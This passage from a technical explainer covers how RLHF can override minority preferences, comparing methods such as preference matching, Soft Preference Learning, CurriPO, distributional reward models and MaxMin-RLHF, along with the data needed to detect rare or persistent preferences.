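Preference collapse occurs when the reference model gives almost all the probability to one of two responses and the policy therefore does too, whatever the raters preferred. To see whether this happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and compared the reference model's preference probabilities with the reward model's. The reference model's were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread.

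They suspect that length is responsible. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word). If every extra token has a probability of one half, a response with 20 more tokens is about a million times less probable. An answer about college costs that adds a line on the Pell Grant would therefore start out less probable than the same answer without it.

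However, comparing the probabilities of two exact texts overstates the difference users would notice. The longer answer can be worded in many more ways, and all the versions that mention the grant may together have a substantial probability.

### Matching the output to the votes

In May 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a term that doesn't involve the reference model. Their method, preference matching, maximises

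$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The added term, $-\log \pi$, is larger for responses the policy gives less often. Its average over the policy's output is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across responses.

In the 70 to 30 example, the majority's answer scores 0.85 higher than the minority's. If the policy gives the majority's answer 70% of the time and the minority's 30%, the added terms are 0.36 for the majority's answer and 1.20 for the minority's. This cancels the difference in score, so the policy gains nothing by shifting towards either answer.

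The general argument uses the distribution that matches the reward model's preferences, $\pi_{\text{PM}}(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)} / \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}$. With two responses, this gives each one exactly its share of the votes. The objective for a prompt can then take the form

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{PM}}\big) + \log \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}$$

The second part doesn't depend on the policy, so the sum is highest when the divergence in the first part is zero, which happens only when the policy equals $\pi_{\text{PM}}$. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other added term gives this result, apart from variations that leave the ideal policy unchanged.

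Without a reference model, though, little prevents the policy from writing gibberish. Most strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model's training data contains almost none of them, so its scores for them are unreliable. When the researchers applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, its perplexity rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, and high values here went with unnatural text. The researchers therefore switched to a conditional version, which keeps the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability and uses the new term for the rest.

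They tested this version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, two open Meta models that were small even in 2024. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and measured the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. With the rewards at their original scale, the average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 on OPT-1.3B.

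The paper's headline improvement for OPT-1.3B is larger, at 41%, but for that run the researchers first divided the rewards by 0.1. They argue that rescaled rewards may better approximate people's true preferences. However, this rescaling turns a 70 to 30 preference into 4,800 to 1 before matching begins, so closely matching those rewards would do little to preserve a minority view.

A divergence of 1.57 is still large. A policy would reach it on a prompt if it nearly always chose a response that the reward model gives only a 21% chance. Llama-2-7B's responses also became more than twice as long, and their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is supposed to raise it. Xiao and colleagues' experiments compared pairs of responses without identifying any groups of raters. They therefore don't establish that collapse affects underrepresented groups disproportionately,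 although Raheja and Pochhi write that Xiao and colleagues showed this.

Xiao and colleagues want the output to match the votes only on prompts that have no single correct answer. If a fifth of raters overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, an assistant that matched the votes would omit the warning a fifth of the time.

### Separate weights for variety and caution

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two parts. The penalty equals a cross-entropy, $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is high when the policy writes text that is improbable under the reference model, minus the policy's own entropy, $H(\pi)$. Standard training gives both parts the weight $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, weights them separately:

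$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\alpha$ controls variety and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference model restrains the policy. For two responses, the ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the votes count at their actual odds, and a small $\beta$ weakens the reference model's influence. If the reference model and the raters both favour an answer 9 to 1, then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ give odds of about 11 to 1, close to the raters' own. Developers can train this way with a modified DPO loss.

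The usual way to get more varied output is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities for each token separately. At temperatures much above 1, improbable tokens appear often enough to make the text incoherent. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses without changing their ranking.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a small open model. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, the DPO-trained model frequently reused the same name for the doctor, while Soft Preference Learning produced more variety. They then plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine combinations, and in six of them it beat every sampling method they tried.

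The extra variety helped on difficult maths problems when the model could make many attempts, but it lowered accuracy when the model had only one. On the hardest group of grade-school problems, at least one of 128 attempts succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 49% for standard DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature. On the easiest group, single-attempt accuracy fell from 34% to 24%. The advantage on hard problems became inconsistent when the researchers added min-p sampling, which discards very improbable tokens.

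Most of these settings fall well short of proportional representation. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference model, a 70 to 30 split becomes about 1,200 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.12$, near the values used for the maths problems, and 69 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for the doctor stories. The split stays at 70 to 30 only when $\alpha$ reaches 1, but Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values and intermediate ones worked best.

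They suggest that noise in the data may be part of the reason. In the dataset they used for the chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random. Exaggerating the majority's preference then works like a majority vote, which removes real minority preferences along with mistakes.

Slocum and colleagues also had the models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the model's positions varied more than under standard DPO. But the researchers didn't compare those positions with the opinions of any real population, so the test doesn't show whether minority views appeared in the right proportions.

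### Does a random share help anyone?

A user usually sees one answer to a question and wants it to suit her. If an assistant matches a 95 to 5 split in preference between tables and plain paragraphs by using plain paragraphs in 5% of its responses, a screen-reader user still gets an unsuitable format 19 times out of 20, and some people who wanted a table get plain paragraphs.

The admissions chatbot has the same problem. If it always leaves out the Pell Grant, 80% of students get the answer they prefer. If it mentions the grant at random in 20% of its answers, that share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Poorer students do better than before, but they still miss the information four times out of five.

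Choosing between the answers at random doesn't maximise average benefit either. With the earlier figures, always leaving the grant out gives an average of 1.2 units less benefit per student than always mentioning it. Leaving it out 80% of the time reduces that gap only to 0.96 units. Average benefit changes linearly with the probability of mentioning the grant, so a random mixture can never beat the better of the two fixed answers.

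The case for proportional output is stronger when the concern is what a whole population reads. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 55% of people favour one option for reducing income inequality and the rest are split among three others. An assistant that gives the majority's option 99% of the time could reinforce the dominant view across millions of conversations. Even then, an answer that explains all four options would usually be more useful to the person asking than a randomly chosen opinion.

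*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting the assistant to each user instead, through the prompt, further training or both. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several ways to do this with a personal reward model, which scores responses for one user. A developer can train a separate policy for each user, which is expensive, or use the personal scores to steer a shared policy as it generates a response. A simpler option is to generate several responses with the shared policy and show the user the one her reward model scores highest.

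This last option works better when the shared policy gives varied answers, because a reward model can only choose among the candidates it receives. If the policy gives a minority's preferred answer 30% of the time, a set of 16 candidates includes it 99.7% of the time. If policy training has reduced that rate to 1 in 4,800, only 0.3% of such sets include it, so even a perfect personal reward model can rarely choose it.

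### When accurate scores are hard to optimise

Training a separate policy for each user can still leave some people poorly served. Kim and Choi (2026) argue in *To Go Far, Go Together* that some users' reward models are much harder to optimise than others, even when they predict those users' choices accurately. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trying things and moving towards whatever scores better. If everything it tries at first is far from what a user wants, the scores may differ too little to guide it, or they may lead it to a mediocre solution from which small changes bring no improvement.

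Kim and Choi showed this with simulated robots and up to 100 scripted users. Some users cared only about the robot's speed, while others also cared about its energy use or height. They trained each user's reward model until it predicted at least 90% of held-out choices correctly, then measured how well the resulting policy satisfied the user on a scale from 0 to 1. In the test where 100 users wanted a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah to run at different speeds, satisfaction averaged 0.352 under conventional training, but was only 0.001 for the worst-served user.

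The poorly served users mostly wanted high speeds, which were hard to reach from the starting policy. They weren't a numerical minority, since the researchers drew target speeds evenly from a range. More training didn't solve the problem. For a target speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even when the researchers increased training from 400,000 steps to 3.2 million. A bonus for trying unfamiliar behavior helped but didn't close the gap.

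Kim and Choi's remedy, CurriPO, uses policies trained for some users as starting points for others. A policy that has learned to run at moderate speed, for example, is a better starting point for learning to run fast than one that can barely move. The procedure works as follows:

1. It tests every saved policy against every user's reward model.
2. It sets aside users whom no saved policy serves reasonably well yet. From the rest, it picks the user who is currently served worst.
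3. It trains a new policy for that user, starting from the saved policy that suits her best, with a KL penalty that limits how far the new policy can move in one stage.
4. It saves the result and repeats. At the end, each user gets whichever saved policy her own reward model scores highest.

In the HalfCheetah speed test, this raised average satisfaction from 0.352 to 0.512 and the worst-served user's satisfaction from 0.001 to 0.235. Training time for 100 users fell from 22 hours to 1.6 hours because users shared policies. The order of training made a large difference. In a test with 12 users, CurriPO scored 0.445 for a target speed of 5, but 0.128 when the researchers shuffled the intermediate stages.

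Results were weaker on Hopper, a one-legged robot. With 100 users, the worst-served user's satisfaction stayed below 0.1 in every Hopper test, though the other methods did even worse.

Kim and Choi leave language models to future work. The problem may be milder for language models because an assistant starts from a reference model that can already write in many styles, whereas their robots started from a random policy. The assistant can probably learn easily to write plain paragraphs for a screen-reader user. Training is more likely to struggle when a user wants something the reference model almost never writes, because it would then produce few examples for the reward model to score.

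The experiments also assume an accurate reward model for every user, which may not be realistic for language models. *PAFO* (2026) finds that personal reward models are substantially less accurate for users with minority preferences. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalised answers reached a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings, although trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

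## How much data does a rare preference need, and how can it be told from error?

Reward models often predict minority preferences badly because their training data contains few examples of them. If 1% of users share a preference and a developer recruits 100 raters at random, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them holds it. With 300 raters, the chance falls to about 5%. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random from its users, there would have been about a 67% chance that none of them held such a preference.

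A group can be on the panel and still provide almost no data about its preference. Suppose the group makes 1% of the comparisons, its preference matters on 0.5% of prompts, and the developer collects 100,000 comparisons. Only about 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 5 comparisons will express the preference. The true number may be lower, since a screen-reader user can't vote against tables when neither response contains one.

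Asking several people about each pair gives only a rough estimate of how common a rare preference is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a preference share estimated from $m$ raters as $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the true share. For a 5% minority and five raters, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, twice the share. Reducing it to 1 point requires 475 raters for that pair.

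### How the error shrinks

Suppose members of a group choose plain paragraphs over a table 95% of the time, so the correct score gap for them is $\ln 19$, or 2.94. The standard error of a gap fitted to $n$ of their comparisons is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. With 100 comparisons this is 0.46, and with 400 it is 0.23. With only five, there is a 77% chance that all the votes agree, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. If one comparison in 20,000 expresses the preference, as in the example above, a developer who collects comparisons at random needs 8 million to get 400 useful ones.

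The same square-root pattern holds for a reward model that has to generalise to new responses. Take the linear form used earlier, where a score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and fit the weights to group $g$ alone. A standard statistical bound then has the form

$$\|\hat\phi_g - \phi_g\|_\Sigma \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\hat\phi_g$ is the fitted list of weights, $\phi_g$ is the correct one, $n_g$ is the number of comparisons from the group, and $C$ depends on how large the score gaps can be. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that an error counts only as far as it changes score gaps on pairs like those in the data. If the group's pairs never differed in their use of tables, the bound says nothing about the weight on tables.

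Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons from the group. Comparisons from other users don't count towards $n_g$, but they can still help indirectly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that learning many users' preferences together substantially reduces the number of comparisons each user must supply.

Assuming a linear reward also lowers the estimate of how much data is needed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards that vary smoothly with the features but needn't be linear. The estimation error then shrinks at best as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. With $\alpha = 2$ and only 10 features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data, compared with four times for a linear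 reward.

### More raters, or more comparisons from each?

Ten thousand comparisons from 100 people are worth less than ten thousand from 10,000 people, because members of the same group also differ from one another. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, quantify this for reward models that know which rater made each comparison. They scale the training loss to lie between 0 and 1 and ask how far its average over the collected data can be from its average over the whole population. With $m$ raters who each judge $n$ pairs, the difference is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

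$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta)$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies, on average, across one rater's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$, so collecting more comparisons from each rater doesn't reduce the part that comes from differences between raters. The developer can reduce that part only by recruiting more raters.

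The table shows the bound for made-up values of $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$ and $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$, at 95% confidence.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater. But it limits only the error in the average loss over all users, and the error for a small group can be much larger. If the average is off by 0.006, the loss for a group of 1% could be off by 0.6. The bound also applies only to a single fixed reward model. A second result from Barreto and colleagues covers choosing the best model from a set, and its bound loosens as the set gets richer. A model that can tell users apart may therefore need more data than an ordinary one when users all agree.

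### Persistent dissent and occasional error

Suppose 5% of comparisons go against the majority. This could happen because every rater makes a mistake 5% of the time, or because 5% of raters always prefer the other response. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data looks the same in both cases. But the developer should ignore errors and may need to act on a real preference.

Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes a steady minority from error. If the 5% dissent comes from independent mistakes, a rater dissents both times with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If it comes from a steady minority, 5% of raters dissent both times. Among 200 raters, the developer would expect ten double dissents from a steady minority and probably none or one from error.

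Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general measure. They compare how often two different raters disagree about a pair with how often one rater disagrees with herself, and prove that

$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between raters in their underlying tendency to favour one response. In both versions of the example, two different raters disagree 9.5% of the time. If mistakes are the cause, a rater also contradicts herself 9.5% of the time, and $\tau$ is zero. If a steady minority is the cause, nobody contradicts herself, and the whole 9.5% is persistent.

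A third possibility is that some raters don't care. If 10% of them see no difference and pick at random because the form demands a choice, 5% of the votes again go against the majority. If the same people are indifferent each time, 2.5% of raters dissent both times. But the figures would be the same if 2.4% of raters always dissented and the rest erred 2.6% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and that a developer also has to let raters answer "no preference".

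The simulations used only artificial data, with 512 anonymous votes per question and up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstention option. Only the combination of these data reliably showed whether to average the disagreement away, adapt to the user or ask further questions. The mathematical guarantee requires far more data. If $\tau$ lies 0.1 from the decision threshold, determining which side it is on with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 repeated pairs on a single question. This is a worst-case figure, but it suggests that a developer would have to pool many similar prompts.

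Having each rater judge more than one pair also raises the bound from Barreto and colleagues only slightly. The bound is 0.0062 with 10,000 raters who judge one pair each, and 0.0069 with 5,000 raters who judge two pairs each. Using a new rater for every comparison makes the average slightly more accurate, but the developer then cannot tell a minority preference from carelessness.

### Persistent doesn't mean right

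Double dissent shows something stable about the rater, but it may not be a preference. She may have misread the instructions, or she may always pick the response on the left. If she sees the same pair twice in an hour, she may remember her first answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related concern that changes in the rater's state may explain some labels. Two votes cast in one session while she is tired could share the same mistake, and datasets usually contain no direct measure of her state. Spacing out the repeats and using different prompts that test the same preference would reduce these problems.

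Some methods make the opposite mistake and treat a steady dissenter as careless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes a common approach that gives each rater a reliability parameter but uses one reward function for everyone. If a screen-reader user keeps voting against tables that most people like, the model can fit her votes only by assigning her low reliability, which also discounts her other votes. The survey adds that a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, which a single parameter can't represent. A rater's consistency with herself is better evidence of reliability than her agreement with the majority, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines a ratio of this kind as a test of whether labels reflect valid preferences.

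### What repeats reveal about stakes

A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model votes against her own interest more often when little is at stake, so repeated votes also carry information about intensity. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats a developer needs to rank options by their average value to users. If a person chooses an option with probability $p$, its value to her relative to the alternative is proportional to

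$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

With $d$ votes from the same person on the same task, a developer can estimate the first $d$ terms without bias. One vote gives only the first term, $2p - 1$, and averaging that over people gives only the vote share. A single comparison per person can therefore produce the wrong ranking, even with unlimited people. Each further vote adds a term, and the sum of the omitted terms shrinks exponentially.

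The required number of repeats therefore grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must get right. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. A simpler method estimates each person's value within fixed limits and then averages the estimates. The number of repeats it needs grows with $1/\Delta^2$, because cutting estimates off at the limits biases them. Existing data falls short of even modest requirements. An early dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each across all prompts.

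The result assumes that no one's stakes exceed a known limit, and its constants depend on how decisively people vote, becoming enormous for intense preferences. A student who would gain 5 units from an answer votes against it about once in 150 comparisons, and one who would gain 20 units does so about once in 500 million. Telling these two students apart would take hundreds of repeats of the same question, and either student would stop answering seriously before then.

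### How much must the developer know about raters?

Shirali and colleagues study what a developer can learn at three levels of information about raters. A developer can't reliably infer the ranking by average value from anonymous votes. The researchers prove that the usual estimation methods can't even recover how much value varies between users from such votes.

If the developer knows only that two votes came from the same person, a partial correction becomes possible. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average difference in value between two responses and $V$ its variance across users. The pooled win rate is then approximately

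$$p \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Standard DPO ignores the second term. To estimate $V$, Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict $J$, the chance that one rater would choose the same response twice, and use

$$V = \frac{J - p^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The numerator repeats the double-dissent calculation. In the example, it is 0.0025 − 0.0025 = 0 if errors cause the dissent and 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475 if a steady minority does. The two votes don't have to be on the same prompt, because the model learns to predict $J$ from votes on different prompts, though it then has to extrapolate.

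In a simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average value. The approximation fails when some people have much more at stake than others. In the earlier example, where ninety people would lose 1 unit and ten would gain 20, it gives a win rate of −1.1 instead of the true 0.34.

At the highest level of information, a representative of every type of user votes on every pair. Shirali and colleagues found a training loss that leads to the right policy in this case, but it uses only the pairs on which everyone agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote goes to the second response and not the first are

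$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

where $\Delta_u$ is what type $u$ gains from the second response. Unanimous votes therefore reveal total value, because people with a lot at stake almost never join a unanimous vote against their own interest. With more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard every disagreement.

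Discarding split votes can waste nearly all the data. Suppose there are ten types of user, nine of whom would lose 1 unit from an answer while one would gain 20. Their unanimous votes almost always favour the answer, which is correct, but only about one panel in 136,000 is unanimous. In Shirali and colleagues' language-model experiment, this approach raised the trained policy's agreement with average value from 67.4% to 71.7%, but the simulated users voted repeatedly until they agreed, which real panels would not do. As a more practical method, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the result. This uses every vote, but it requires enough data to learn each type's preferences.

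*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend ternary or richer feedback when the groups are unobserved. Some pipelines already collect something close to this. Each InstructGPT ranking, for example, contains several comparisons known to come from one person, although that link is lost if the developer separates them before training.

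### A spread of scores

When nobody has recorded who voted, a reward model can still indicate that a response divides people. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every response, and the loss for a comparison in which $a$ beat $b$ is

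$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A response that wins and loses unpredictably against similar rivals gets a large $s$. In the categorical version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that most people like and a few detest. The spread is meant to remain however much data the developer collects, since it describes variation in the votes and not the model's own lack of data.

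To measure how much of the variation comes from hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version of the explained-variance statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

The measure equals 1 when the prompt and response fully determine the score, and is lower when something unrecorded also affects the score. It was tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing the model which comparisons were which.

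| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the hidden mixture. But the categorical model gave a value of 0.53 for the harmlessness data, and the other model gave the same value for the combined data, so no particular value indicates a problem. A developer can compare datasets only by using the same version of the method for each.

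The spread also helped in choosing responses. Without using it, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer to 32.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. Scoring each response cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its distribution, reduced the categorical model's rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with or without cautious scoring, two percentage points below the standard model's.

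Detection was easy here because each standard supplied half the labels. A group that supplied 1% would add only about a twenty-fifth as much variance as an even split with the same difference in value, so $r^2$ would barely change. The method also treats carelessness as hidden context. A developer can use a wide spread to find responses to examine, but whoever reads them still has to work out whether raters were confused or wanted different things.

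### Why comparisons can't fix the spread

The mean-and-variance version has another problem, which earlier researchers had noticed and Fang and colleagues formalized in May 2026. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the fraction inside $\Phi$ unchanged, so the model predicts the same votes. The size of the spread therefore has no meaning on its own. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the predictions either.

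The $r^2$ statistic is the same after both changes, because doubling multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor. However, raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the factor could differ between prompts without affecting any predicted vote. In that case $r^2$ would change, and so would any ranking of prompts by how much they divide people. When Fang and colleagues trained such a model on real data, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that it hadn't separated quality from disagreement.

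They propose adding coarse quality labels, such as "bad", "normal" and "good". These establish whether a response passes two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares of judgments above each threshold. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, suppose 84% of judgments put a response above the lower threshold and 16% put it above the upper one. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1. Two labels are enough because the mean and standard deviation are the only unknowns.

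Fang and colleagues tested this on four public datasets with recorded disagreement. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on one of them, MultiPref, reached 73.2% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark without the quality labels and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. On a second benchmark, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, slightly higher than one of the new variants, which scored 58.2%.

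The quality labels in these tests came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from the raters. The proof requires the labels to reflect the same differences of opinion as the votes, and one automated judge can't show how people differ. Some of the gain may also come from the judge's knowledge of good answers, which the ordinary models didn't receive. The proof supports asking human raters for coarse quality labels, but the experiments didn't test this.

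### Keeping each rater's labels

Much of this difficulty arises because developers discard information they already have. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) write in *Position* that the major public preference datasets either have one rater per comparison or combine several raters' answers into one label. They argue that dataset builders should release every individual label, as HelpSteer2's did in an update after first releasing only average ratings.

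Those labels have already been useful. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models give similar scores whether raters agree or are divided, while distributional models trained on individual ratings can identify divisive responses. Xu and colleagues also cite its findings that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those disagreements, so it would be wrong to treat most of them as noise.

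Separate labels on one pair show whether people are split, but an identifier that follows each rater across comparisons is needed to show whether the same people keep dissenting. Barreto and colleagues point out that the identifier can be an arbitrary number and that developers already have this information when they collect the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that published datasets don't reliably include it. Someone with unusual preferences may be recognisable from her votes, so privacy is a reasonable objection to publishing identifiers, but developers can still use them internally.

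### When the prompt is rare

Rater identifiers don't help with a preference that everyone shares but that matters only on unusual prompts. Nearly all raters want a dangerous drug interaction named first, but few prompts involve one. If one prompt in 2,000 does, a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, with 33,000 prompts, contains about 16. Asking a hundred people about each would establish the right answers to those 16 very precisely, but it would add little information about how to answer a new prompt that involves a different kind of risk.

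*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* proposes to address this inside the reward model. It hypothesises that a reward model develops circuits, or groups of neurons that work together, which respond mainly to rare situations. It states that the loss on rare prompts is at most

$$L_{\text{tail}} \le L_{\text{head}} + \frac{C\sqrt{k \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{tail}}}} + \beta\, D$$

where $L_{\text{head}}$ is the loss on common prompts, $k$ is the number of these specialised circuits, $N_{\text{tail}}$ is the number of rare training examples, and $D$ measures how differently the rare and common circuits behave. In this formula, $C$ and $\beta$ are constants. The middle term has the same square-root form as the earlier bounds, but the paper gives no proof.

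The proposed procedure first looks for neurons that are more active on rare prompts than on common ones, then alters their activity to check that they affect the score. It ranks the circuits by how inconsistent they are on similar prompts, how much a small disturbance changes the score, and how few rare prompts activate them. Training then concentrates on the weakest circuits, using generated prompts that activate them strongly, a penalty for erratic activity, and a gradually increasing weight on rare examples.

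*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* is a position paper with no experiments, so whether reward models contain such circuits, and whether strengthening them would help, remains untested. The procedure also needs a set of prompts already marked as rare and a correct score for every prompt it generates. A language model could easily write a thousand new questions about drug interactions, but someone who knows pharmacology would still have to judge the answers.

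## Can a minority group be found in the data and protected?

A developer can sometimes find a minority group from its members' votes alone, then train the assistant to serve that group better. This has worked most clearly with simulated raters, when the group made up at least a fifth of them. With smaller groups, the reward model meant to represent the minority is often too inaccurate to help.

### Sorting raters by their votes

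*MaxMin-RLHF* starts from data in which nobody has recorded the raters' groups. The developer needs to know only which comparisons came from the same rater, and must choose the number of groups. The procedure is a version of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models when the group labels are missing:

1. Start with a separate reward model for each group.
2. For each rater, calculate how probable each reward model makes her recorded choices, and assign her to the model that makes them most probable.
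3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models stop changing much.

In symbols, rater $h$ goes to the group

$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of her comparisons and $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

In the earlier example, screen-reader users choose plain paragraphs over a table 95% of the time, and everyone else 30% of the time. If a rater chooses plain paragraphs five times out of five, her votes are $(0.95/0.3)^5 \approx 318$ times as probable under the screen-reader model as under the other model. So once both models exist, a few relevant comparisons are enough to identify her group. Comparisons on which the groups agree reveal almost nothing about a rater's group, so a rater who never saw a table could be assigned to either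 one.

Getting those two models is harder. *MaxMin-RLHF* tested the procedure on 60 simulated raters with opposed preferences, and after four rounds the procedure had assigned every rater to the correct group. But the raters were split evenly between the two groups, so each reward model could learn from half the data. The test doesn't show that the procedure would find three dissenters among 60 raters, whose model would have only a twentieth of the comparisons to learn from.

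### Training for whoever is served worst

Once each group has a reward model, the developer trains one policy for all of them with the max-min objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; F_u(\pi)$$

At each step, the algorithm estimates $F_u(\pi)$, the average score minus the KL penalty, for every group. It picks the group with the lowest value and makes one reinforcement learning update towards that group's reward. When that group's value rises above another group's, training switches to the other group.

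This objective doesn't depend on group size, so a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons counts as much as one that supplies 99%, provided that the smaller group's reward model is accurate.

*MaxMin-RLHF* tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with three pairs of simulated groups. The first pair, P1, is the one described earlier, in which one group wanted answers pitched at a child and the other wanted them pitched at a PhD student. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. The ratios are the number of raters in group A to the number in group B.

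| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
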